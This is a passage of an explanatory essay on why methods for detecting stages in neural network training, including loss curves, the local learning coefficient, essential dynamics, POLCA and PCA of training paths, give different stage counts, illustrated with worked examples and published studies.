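# Why methods for detecting training stages disagree on how many stages there are

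## How a training run is divided into stages

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many small steps. Each step is meant to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. Researchers have long described training as a sequence of stages because progress is uneven. A network may improve quickly, stall, and then improve again as it picks up a different skill. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) traces the theory back to work from 1995 on small networks, whose progress stalled until their internal units specialised. Today the idea matters most in developmental interpretability, the study of networks through the way they form. One of that field's guiding questions, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is which stages come before a given mechanism appears.

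Published methods for dividing a training run into stages do not always agree on how many there are. One small transformer (the type of network behind current language models), trained on regression problems, has three, five or nine stages depending on how one counts them.

### Checkpoints, signals and detectors

Researchers cannot usually study every step of a run, so they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen steps. At each checkpoint they compute some quantity, such as the loss, called the signal. Plotted over the run, the signal forms a curve, and researchers use a rule to mark certain points on it as boundaries. A stage is the stretch of training between two boundaries, and dividing a stage more finely gives substages.

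The same signal can give different numbers of stages, depending on the rule used to find the boundaries. For example, an invented curve might flatten out at four points, where its slope is 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.2. A rule that accepts only a slope of exactly zero finds one boundary and therefore two stages. A rule that accepts slopes up to 0.05 finds four stages, and one that accepts slopes up to 0.3 finds five. A stage count therefore depends on the whole detector, meaning the signal together with the rule and settings that turn it into boundaries. Checkpoint spacing is one of those settings, since a pause of 300 steps can be missed when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

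### Reading the loss curve

The loss is the signal that takes the least extra computation, because training computes it anyway. People usually inspect it by eye, looking for steep drops separated by plateaus. Theory gives some reason to expect this shape. Near certain points in the space of weights, the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to choose the direction of each update, almost vanishes, so the weights change slowly until they move away from those points. The effect is stronger when training starts from very small weights.

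People who identify stages by eye also rely on settings, but they leave them unstated. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), a study of an alternative to the standard way of sending error signals through a network, gives explicit settings for detecting a plateau. Its rule averages the loss over five points and compares it with a reference, the loss of a predictor that ignores its input. A plateau exists if the averaged loss stays within 3% of the reference for at least 50 steps, while accuracy stays no more than five percentage points above what always guessing the most common class would achieve. The plateau ends when the loss first falls below 90% of the reference. This rule excludes a pause of 40 steps, as well as a long pause later in training at half the reference loss. Detecting only one kind of plateau suits the study's purpose, but someone who wanted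 a full list of stages would need a different rule.

Researchers also differ on which part of the curve they call a stage. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trains an agent to find a short path through a grid and tracks its regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. The paper calls the plateaus phases, during which the agent behaves consistently, and treats the drops as quick transitions between them. Other work treats the plateaus as boundaries and the periods of change as stages. On a run with three plateaus and two drops, the first convention gives three stages and the second gives two.

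Some loss curves are hard to divide into stages under either convention. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on text, and its test loss fell without clear plateaus. They therefore used two other signals, one based on the model's weights and one on its outputs. They applied the same signals to the small transformer trained on regression problems, which has to solve each problem from examples in its input.

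### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the loss landscape is near a given set of weights, which is roughly how much the weights can change without raising the loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, drawing on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same function.

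The definition starts from weights w* at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss. Consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it follows a power law:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (In general, a logarithmic factor also multiplies the right-hand side.) A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so a relatively large volume remains even under a strict limit on the loss, and the landscape is more degenerate. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information, as approximately the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time an already small error is halved.

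A toy loss with three weights shows where the exponent comes from. Let the loss be w₁² + w₂⁴, so that the third weight has no effect. Keeping w₁² below ε confines w₁ to a range whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), and keeping w₂⁴ below ε confines w₂ to a range whose width is proportional to ε^(1/4), while w₃ can take any value. The quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to the LLC, the quartic one 1/4 and the unused one 0, for a total of 3/4. Cutting ε by a factor of 16 therefore reduces the volume by a factor of 8, compared with 64 if all three directions were quadratic.

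Replacing w₁² with 100w₁² does not change the LLC, so the LLC does not measure how steep the valley is. One also cannot always add up directions in this way. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the LLC is only 1/4 for the product w₁²w₂⁴.

Nobody can compute such volumes directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC from samples. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

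λ̂(w*) = nβ(E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w*))

Here n is the number of training samples and ℓₙ is the average loss on them. The expectation E is over weights w near w*, drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and the localisation strength γ keeps the samples close to w*. In practice the samples come from a noisy form of gradient descent that starts at w*. If the landscape is degenerate, this process easily reaches points of low loss, so the difference in brackets and the estimate both stay small.

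The toy loss provides a check. With γ left out of the calculation, random movement raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ) along a quadratic direction, 1/(4nβ) along a quartic direction, and 0 along an unused direction. Multiplying these amounts by nβ gives 1/2, 1/4 and 0.

However, the estimate depends on its settings. Lau and colleagues fix β at 1/log n, whereas Hoogland and colleagues prefer a higher temperature because sampling then works better on large datasets. This choice can affect which patterns in the data the estimate reflects. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) prove, under assumptions about the model's gradients, that LLC estimates are insensitive to patterns below a certain size, and they describe β as a "resolution dial". Two LLC curves for the same checkpoints could therefore differ in detail even before anyone applies a rule for boundaries.

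A more basic difficulty is that the definition requires a local minimum, and a checkpoint in the middle of training is typically not at one. If γ is too small, the sampler drifts towards lower loss and the estimate can turn negative. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with strong enough localisation, but in the earlier version of their study they conceded that the method ["goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations"]. Chen and Murfet's partial explanation for this stability is that the estimate reflects a simplified version of the data, without its smallest patterns, so the weights need not be at a strict minimum of the true loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the γ term "ad-hoc" and proposes a different measure of local volume that does without it. For finding stages, the LLC curve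 is best treated as an empirical signal whose value depends on whether its features coincide with other changes in the network.

### From the LLC curve to boundaries

The reason for treating a plateau in this curve as a boundary comes from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred region of weights is the one with the lowest free energy. This is approximately nℓₙ + λ log n, where n is the number of samples, ℓₙ is the loss and λ is the LLC. As n grows, accuracy matters more relative to degeneracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. It becomes the preferred region once 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 samples, and the LLC of the preferred region then jumps. Hoogland and colleagues expect the corresponding changes in larger networks to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them, and they place the boundaries at the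 pauses. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and they present the link as an analogy.

Their plateau rule has four steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a curve through noisy points.
2. Compute the slope of the fitted curve with respect to the logarithm of training time.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero.
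4. Where the slope comes close to zero without reaching it, mark a boundary if the absolute slope is at a local minimum and lies below a chosen tolerance.

The third step handles peaks and troughs, where the LLC switches between rising and falling. The fourth handles places where the curve slows and then continues in the same direction. This step requires a local minimum because otherwise a single slowdown could produce a cluster of neighbouring boundaries. Points that meet a strict tolerance count as plateaus, and Hoogland and colleagues call those that meet only a looser one "near-plateaus".

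Four choices affect the result: the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to use training time or its logarithm, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure runs without further human judgement. For a given fitted curve, changing the tolerance or the time axis doesn't remove a peak, but it can change whether a hesitation counts as a boundary. The slope against log time equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so the same drift per step looks ten times steeper at step 100,000 than at step 10,000. Log time is a sensible choice because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on, but it makes late hesitations harder to accept relative to early ones.

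### Essential dynamics

The other signal, essential dynamics (ED), tracks the network's outputs rather than its weights. It is named after a technique for studying the motion of molecules. At each checkpoint, researchers run the network on the same fixed set of inputs and join the outputs into one long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with a very large number of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues used 1,024 input sequences and 5,000 checkpoints for their regression network, but only 190 checkpoints for the LLC curve of the same run.

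Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these points vary most. Hoogland and colleagues keep the top three, which account for about 78% of the variance in that run, and smooth the path along each. This gives a curve in three dimensions, and plotting the components two at a time gives three plane curves. They look for stage boundaries in these plots.

One looks for a particular kind of bend, called a vertex. At almost any point of a plane curve, one can draw the circle that fits the curve best there, which is small where the bend is tight and large where it is gentle. This circle usually changes along the curve. At a vertex it momentarily stops changing, because the curvature has stopped rising or falling, and the curve briefly follows one circle. For example, the top of the parabola traced by the points (t, 1 − t²) is a vertex. The best-fitting circle there has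 radius 1/2 and its centre at (0, 1/2). The squared distance from that centre to the curve is 1/4 + t⁴, so at t = 0.1 the curve is only about 0.0001 from the circle.

A cusp is the limiting case in which the circle shrinks to a point. The curve's velocity and acceleration are both zero there, and the curve may turn sharply. Too few checkpoints can make a vertex look like a sharp corner. Hoogland and colleagues explain a corner that earlier researchers saw in a language model's path this way.

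They ignore features that appear in only one plot, because a bend there could easily come from the smoothing or the angle of view. They look for a form, a point in output space around which the whole three-dimensional curve turns. To infer a form, they require a vertex or a cusp at the same step in all three plots, and the centres of the circles must be projections of a single point (a cusp serves as its own centre). In their study, the forms corroborate boundaries already found with the LLC. If one counts the forms themselves instead, ED becomes a detector with its own settings, including the inputs, the number of components and the width of the smoothing.

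### When two detectors disagree

Two detectors can return different numbers of stages for the same run for several reasons. The lower count may come from a signal too coarse to register real changes. The higher count may include false stages, because principal component analysis can produce smooth turns even from a random walk. Either count may depend mainly on a setting, such as the tolerance in the plateau rule or the penalty that statistical changepoint methods apply to each added boundary. Or both counts may be right, if the finer division keeps every boundary of the coarser one and adds substages between them.

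## The view that coarse signals hide real stages

The higher count may be right. For Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the loss suggests three stages, while the LLC gives five, or nine with a looser tolerance. On this view, the extra stages are real changes that the coarser detectors miss.

The loss can hide changes because it is an average over many examples. If it falls by 0.3 on half the examples and rises by 0.3 on the other half, the average stays the same. A change can also be too small to notice in the average. If the loss falls by 1 on only one example in a hundred, the average falls by 0.01, which random variation between steps can easily mask.

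### A network with two known changes

To show that a detector has missed a stage, we need a training run whose true history is known. A deep linear network can provide one. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so two layers can compute only what a single layer could, but they learn differently. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations that describe this network's training.

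The network has to learn associations between inputs and outputs. These associations split into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength s. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same authors, gives an example where the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the outputs are properties such as moving or having petals. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the one that separates birds from fish, because it explains more of the data.

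Let a be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. It starts at a small value a₀ and ends at s. If the starting weights are suitably aligned, the modes do not affect each other, and each follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small, so the mode rises along an S-shaped curve. The network has learned half of it at

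t = τ ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

Stronger modes therefore come first. The table applies the formula to some invented strengths, with a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1.

| Strength of mode | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 9.5 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 |

Suppose the data contain only the modes of strength 10 and 2. At t = 0.69 the network has learned 99% of the first mode and less than 1% of the second. The network learns in two periods with a pause between them, so a detector that finds only one has missed a real stage.

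That mistake is easy to make with the loss. The squared error is the sum of (s − a)² over the modes. It starts at about 104, and the second mode contributes 4 of that, or about 4%. The curve drops steeply, stays between 3.9 and 3.6 from t = 0.7 to t = 1.2, and then falls to zero. On a plot whose axis runs from 0 to 104, the second drop is barely visible, and a rule that ignores drops smaller than 5% of the initial loss would skip it. A logarithmic axis would show both drops clearly. The second drop can still be detected from the loss here, as long as random variation is much smaller than 4 units.

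The second change is easier to see in the path of the network's outputs than in the loss. If the two learned amounts are plotted as coordinates, the path runs from near (0, 0) to near (10, 0), then turns at a right angle and continues to (10, 2). The second leg is 2 of the path's 12 units, or 17%. The two modes differ by a factor of 5 in the path but 25 in the loss, because the loss squares the distances. Essential dynamics uses such paths, so it has an advantage over the loss when a later change is small.

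Neither signal can separate changes that happen together. If the second strength is 9.5 instead of 2, the half-learning times are 0.46 and 0.48, while each mode takes more than 0.2 to rise from 10% to 90%, so the loss has a single drop. When the network has learned half of the first mode, it has already learned 40% of the second, so the output path bows slightly but has no corner. Both signals indicate one stage, although the network has learned two modes. Someone who knew the modes could plot them separately but would still find no pause between them.

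The pause also depends on how training starts. With strengths of 10 and 2 but a₀ = 0.1, the network reaches 10% of the second mode at t = 0.19, well before it reaches 90% of the first at t = 0.34. A single-layer network has no pause. Saxe and colleagues show that each of its modes approaches its final strength exponentially, at the same rate whatever the strength. Starting from zero, it learns half of each mode by t = 0.69, and its output path is a straight line. It learns the same function as the two-layer network, so neither the data nor the final function determines the number of stages.

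The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and specially aligned starting weights. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that it roughly matched linear networks with small random starting weights, as well as a nonlinear network on the same task. They caution that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. The example proves that a coarse detector can miss a real stage, but it doesn't show how often this happens in transformers.

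### What happens while the loss is flat

The best-known evidence from a transformer concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it can handle new examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap around like hours on a clock. They worked out that the trained network represents the numbers as waves at five key frequencies and combines the waves using trigonometric identities.

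This gave them two new signals to compute at earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss keeps only the part of the output that uses the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the general method works on its own. The excluded loss removes that part and is computed on the training data, so it stays low for as long as the network can rely on memorised answers. With these signals they divided the run into three phases:

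- **Memorisation** (epochs 0 to 1,400, an epoch being one pass through the training data). The training loss and the excluded loss fall, while the restricted loss and the test loss stay high.
- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). The training loss and the test loss are both flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall.
- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The test loss drops suddenly as the network sheds the memorised solution.

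So for 8,000 of the 14,000 epochs, the network was building its general method while neither ordinary loss moved much. The ordinary losses show two stages if only periods of visible change count, and the new signals add a third. If plateaus also count, the ordinary losses already show three stages, and the new signals only describe what happens during the middle one.

The boundaries are also less firm than the exact epoch numbers make them seem. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to a wider family of algebraic tasks, found the same phases but called them "partially overlapping". Researchers also need to understand the finished network before they can compute the restricted and excluded losses. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general criterion for predicting when the transition will occur.

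Researchers might choose the flat part of a curve after seeing where the interesting changes fall. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) avoided this problem in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* by fixing their window in advance. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout this window, the training loss in every run varied by less than 8% and the network classified all its training examples correctly. Meanwhile, accuracy on new examples rose from zero to above 90%.

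They also separated two changes within the window, finding that the network's hidden features became useful well before the network could make full use of them. At various points in training, they fitted a new output layer to these features, using only the training data and leaving the network itself unchanged. Predictions from this layer reached 90% accuracy on new examples more than 3,000 updates before the network's own predictions did. Neither change was visible in the training loss.

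Their networks used an unusual training rule that moves the weights a fixed distance (apart from a gradual shrinkage) however small the gradient is, so a flat loss doesn't mean the weights have slowed down. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) also studies this family of training rules. It proves that, for an idealised network, training can find exactly the input directions that the answer depends on while the loss stays within 1% of its starting value. The loss drops only later. Ordinary training may not separate finding the directions from reducing the loss so clearly.

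Gopalani and Hu (2025) used a more standard training method in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. In their main task, a one-layer transformer reads 16 numbers and must produce 16 outputs. The first output is a copy of the first input, and each later one is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17. The loss stays on a plateau for a long time and then falls abruptly.

During the plateau the network already has a partial solution that gets the first output right and most of the others wrong. The same happens in other tasks, such as multi-digit addition, where the network learns the leading digit of the answer (always 0 or 1) early in training. Such a step hardly shows in the loss because one output out of 16 accounts for roughly 6% of the possible reduction in loss on the outputs, if all of them start out equally uncertain.

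The rest of the output is very repetitive at this point. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of neighbouring outputs are identical, and the network's internal states at different positions become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of the network's attention that falls on the positions that matter for each answer. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rises noticeably and the repetition declines, while the loss barely falls. The plateau became shorter when they strengthened attention to these positions and longer when they weakened it, so the slow growth of this attention helps determine when the loss drops.

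Parts of this pattern also appear in larger models. In the Pythia language models tested, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and fell to about 0.43 by step 600.

These results show that a model can learn a good deal during a plateau, but they don't establish that the plateau contains extra stages. The attention measure rises gradually, so there is no obvious place to put a boundary. The repetition measure peaks, so a rule that places boundaries at peaks, as the plateau rule for the LLC does, would divide the plateau there. Gopalani and Hu do not propose this division.

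### One large breakthrough or several small ones

A steep drop in the loss can also hide stages. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. The loss had one conspicuous drop. They compared it with how closely the model's attention followed the grammatical links between words, and with the model's score on BLiMP, a test of whether the model rates an acceptable sentence above a similar unacceptable one.

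The attention signal rose sharply at the start of the drop in loss, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply later in the drop. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret the single drop as two transitions, first in the model's internal structure and then in its grammatical ability. The order was the same in all three runs. The estimated complexity of the model's internal representations also rose between the two transitions, although it fell for most of the rest of training.

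To locate a transition in a curve f, they used the formula

break = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ steps and picks the point where the slope increases most. It returns a step for every curve, even one that is only noise. It can locate the most likely transition, but researchers have to decide on other grounds whether a transition occurred.

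In an appendix to the paper, Chen and colleagues examine whether the model undergoes one big breakthrough or many small ones. They trained a second version of BERT with a penalty that discouraged grammatical attention, and tested how well it could predict a masked word from contexts of different lengths. The model improved in a series of separate jumps, beginning with the longest contexts and moving to shorter ones, while its overall loss fell smoothly.

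The normal model seemed to improve at all context lengths at once. But the jumps came later in that run, where Chen and colleagues had saved fewer checkpoints, so a rapid series of jumps would have looked like a single jump. They leave open whether the jumps were simultaneous, and a better signal computed on the same checkpoints would not settle it.

### Separating the loss by example and direction

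The studies so far looked for changes that researchers could name in advance, such as the growth of a particular circuit or a grammatical skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method that does not require naming the changes first, called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). It divides changes in the loss by individual example and by the direction in which the weights move.

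Suppose the weights move from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ between two checkpoints, and let b be one direction in the space of weights. The change in the loss on example x due to movement along b is approximately

⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

The first factor is the slope of the loss on x in direction b, and the second is the distance the weights moved in that direction. If the slope is −3 and the weights move by 0.1, the contribution is −0.3. POLCA adds a correction for curvature and sums the contributions over time. This gives a separate loss curve for each combination of example and direction.

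The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. At regular intervals, Kangaslahti and colleagues add the direction of greatest curvature that their earlier directions don't already cover. They drop any direction along which the average loss rises over the run, since the weights may only be oscillating there. Within each remaining direction, they also drop the examples whose loss rises. Finally, the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups examples with similar curves and sets outliers aside.

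They first tested the method on adding three-digit numbers, where they knew which skills each answer required, such as producing the digit in a given position or carrying a 1 from the previous column. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters for 10,000 steps and tracked 5,000 output tokens along 50 directions.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions fairly well but not the carries, since at most 51% of the tokens in any cluster involved a carry. With POLCA, the best cluster was 97% carry tokens and contained about 74% of all the carry tokens that the algorithm had not set aside. An older method that attributes loss changes to individual weights produced a cluster with 79% carry tokens.

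They also counted clusters with hidden breakthroughs, meaning those whose average break came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already flattened. They used the formula of Chen and colleagues to find the break in each curve. Hidden breakthroughs appeared in 35.5% of the POLCA clusters, 1.9% of those from the older method and none of those from the ordinary loss.

The result for carries is good evidence that the ordinary loss obscures a real skill, because the carry labels come from arithmetic, not the clustering. But the comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because it uses the best cluster from any clustering, and the ordinary loss is clustered only once, while POLCA clusters once for every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose their clustering settings and type of direction based on performance on this task.

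The count of hidden breakthroughs warrants more caution because the formula always returns a step, so a late break doesn't prove that anything abrupt happened. On a falling loss curve, the formula as written also tends to pick the point where a drop levels off, not where it begins.

In a comparison, random directions still produced a cluster with 90% carry tokens, but only 3.1% of their clusters had a hidden breakthrough, so dividing the loss more finely does not by itself produce many late breaks. The test is less strict than it looks, though, because a random direction in a space of 9 million dimensions captures very little of the weights' movement.

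The choice of directions can also create changes that have no counterpart in behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights that both increase by 1, and the loss on some example has slope 1 along the first weight and −1 along the second. To a first approximation, the loss on that example does not change. Splitting the change by individual weight gives an increase of 1 and a decrease of 1, but splitting it along the two diagonal directions gives zero for both, because the weights move along one diagonal and the loss slopes only along the other. A late drop along one POLCA direction is therefore more convincing when the model's predictions change at the same time.

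In the second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a transformer with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They dropped four directions because the average loss rose along them. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, meaning that one or two parts of speech described most of its tokens or the words just before them.

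One cluster, for instance, contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for one kind of noun phrase while it rose for a similar kind, and later both trends reversed. An average over both kinds would hide much of that movement, so this is a case of cancellation in a real language model.

These clusters are harder to check than the carries because nobody has a complete list of the skills involved in predicting English. A simple label for a cluster is informative only if random groups of tokens would rarely receive one, and English has enough common patterns that they might often receive one. The 22 directions also don't correspond to 22 stages, because several clusters may change at the same time and one direction may contain changes at several times.

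### Where to stop dividing

POLCA can in principle produce 250,000 curves from 5,000 tokens and 50 directions. Someone looking for more groups will nearly always find them. This is the main difficulty for the view that the higher count is right, because if every finer division counts as a discovery, no number of stages could be too high.

In the largest study of individual tokens, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They followed the loss on individual tokens in their contexts. A typical token's loss stayed high, fell within a limited period and then levelled off. The timing was similar when they repeated training with a different random seed. When they aligned these drops in time, the average shape was almost the same for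 web text, mathematics and code.

The tokens differed mainly in when the drop occurred. It came early for common tokens and late for rare ones, and later for code than for books or general web text. Wang and colleagues could closely reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell by combining the typical shape of a drop with the distribution of drop times. As in the deep linear network, the smooth overall curve is made up of S-shaped ones, but here there are far more of them.

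The study strongly supports the claim that a smooth loss conceals more abrupt changes, but it gives much less support to any particular number of stages. The drop times are spread over the whole run, with progressively fewer later on, and they don't divide it into a few distinct periods. Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time for one analysis, but they could as well have used 20 or 80. They also fitted each token with a curve that has exactly one main transition, so their method would not reveal a token that improved in two steps.

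The two-mode network had a clear count because its changes were far apart. In a language model, one would similarly have to show that many changes bunch together, with quieter periods between the bunches. That requires a stopping rule that sets how large a bunch must be and how quiet the gaps must be. POLCA already has such a rule in the arithmetic experiment, where a cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens. The penalties used in changepoint detection play the same role.

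A consistent stopping rule can still divide noise, so the extra boundaries should also match evidence that wasn't used to find them. A common approach is to check whether several measures agree. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several measures of a small model's generated text changed together around steps 230 to 250 in all five runs. For example, the average length of correctly spelled words jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the variety of misspelled words peaked.

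The paper argues that this agreement rules out an artefact of any single measure. That is reasonable, but the measures all describe the same text, and a model that starts to write longer words will change several of them at once. Chen and colleagues' grammar test is more independent of the attention signal that marked their first transition, because it scores the model's preferences between sentences without measuring attention. When they suppressed grammatical attention during training, the sharp rise in the grammar score also disappeared, which is harder to explain if the two transitions were only a product of how they divided the curve.

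## The view that extra stages come from the projection

The higher count may also include stages that the analysis itself creates. Essential dynamics is especially prone to this problem because it relies on finding turns in a path that principal component analysis (PCA) has reduced from thousands of dimensions to three. A smooth path can turn in such a plot even at a step where nothing in particular happened in the network.

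### Why a steady path appears to turn

PCA finds directions called components, and a checkpoint's score on a component is its position along that direction. Once the average has been subtracted from the data, the scores on different components are always uncorrelated over the run.

If the network moves steadily away from its starting point, the first score may rise throughout training. If the second score then only rose or only fell, it would be correlated with the first. Because the two scores are uncorrelated, the second has to change direction at least once, and a plot of the two will bend.

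Small differences in timing can also produce extra components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) gives an example from neuroscience, in which many neurons follow the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. The response of neuron i is then approximately

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

PCA finds one component that looks like the signal and another that looks like its rate of change z′, although there is only one signal. The same algebra applies to a network if many of its outputs follow one S-shaped curve at slightly different times, much as Wang and colleagues found for the losses on individual tokens. An S-shaped curve changes fastest in the middle, so a single transition would give a first score that rises and a second that peaks in the middle of the transition. Someone who took that peak for a stage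 boundary would split one stage into two.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) examines both effects. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on that study, explains that PCA tends to extract waves from any signal that changes smoothly, so very different data can have similar components. Its illustration shows three sets of points with identical principal components: a single cloud, several overlapping clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

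### The components of a random walk

A random walk has no stages, which makes it a useful comparison. Each position is the previous one plus a random step with mean zero. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk when it has many steps and far more dimensions than steps. Any two steps are then nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, which makes the calculation tractable.

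For a walk of n steps, the score on component k at step t is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the total variance is

6/(π²k²)

During the run, the first score moves from one extreme to the other once, the second does so twice, and the third does so three times. Plotting the first score against the second gives a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the run. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that the scores matched the predicted cosines almost perfectly.

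The result holds under several changes that make the walk more like training. Adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, does not change the shares in a long enough walk. A pull towards a central point affects the result only after a while. If each step removes a fraction α of the distance from the centre, the walk behaves like a free one for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre. With α = 0.0001, this change comes after about 5,000 steps, and a simulated walk of 1,000 steps still looked like the cosines. With α = 0.1, it comes after about five steps, and the cosine pattern was unrecognisable.

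Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also tracked the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. Over 1,500 steps in the middle of training, the path of the weights looked almost identical to a random walk, except that the first component accounted for more of the variance. They compare this to a random walk with a steady drift, where the first component lies along the drift and the others are much the same as they would be without it. Essential dynamics uses outputs instead of weights, so this result does not automatically apply to it.

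### Comparing the shares of variance

Hoogland and colleagues' two transformers can be compared with the random walk. The last row of the table shows a calculation for a hypothetical run with ten real stages.

| Path | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Regression model | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
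| Invented run with ten stages | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

The language model's shares are very close to the random walk's. The regression model's first share is also close, but its second is about half as large as the walk's.

Hoogland and colleagues make this kind of comparison elsewhere in their study, for the vectors that the language model uses to represent positions in a text. The PCA plots of these vectors looked like those of a random walk. But the first component explained 94.2% of the variance by step 6,400, compared with about 61% for a random walk, so they concluded that the vectors lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one. The same test would not rule out a random walk for the language model's output path.

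However, a training run can have similar shares without being a random walk. The derivation needs steps of equal length at right angles to one another, and an orderly path can have those too. In the invented run, the outputs move in a straight line during each of ten equally long stages, and each stage is at right angles to all the others. The run has nine real boundaries, but its shares are close to those of a random walk, which has none. Plotted on the first two components, the run is a chain of ten straight segments whose corners lie on a parabola, with the sharpest corner halfway through. Smoothing would make the other eight corners hard to see.

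The shares show that, before looking at any evidence about the network, we should expect a path with three strong components and a smooth bend. We therefore cannot use them to determine whether a path has stages.

### Testing the rule for forms

Hoogland and colleagues anticipated this objection. They treat curves like those of a random walk as the "null hypothesis" for essential dynamics and accept that a turning point alone is weak evidence of an important event. They also plotted each score against time, next to the scores of a simulated random walk. Their transformers' scores resembled the random walk's cosines only during parts of training.

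Their main safeguard is to count only forms, the points around which the path turns in all three plots at once. The cosine formula allows a test of this rule that goes beyond their study. Since a component's variance falls with k², the three scores have heights in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3. Writing y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the scores, the middle of the random walk looks like this:

- **Components 1 and 2.** The curve is the parabola y₂ = y₁² − 1/2, which has a vertex at y₁ = 0.
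- **Components 2 and 3.** The curve is a symmetrical bend, which also has a vertex there.
- **Components 1 and 3.** The curve is y₃ = (4y₁³ − 3y₁)/3. At y₁ = 0 it has an inflection, where it stops bending one way and starts bending the other, so there is no vertex.

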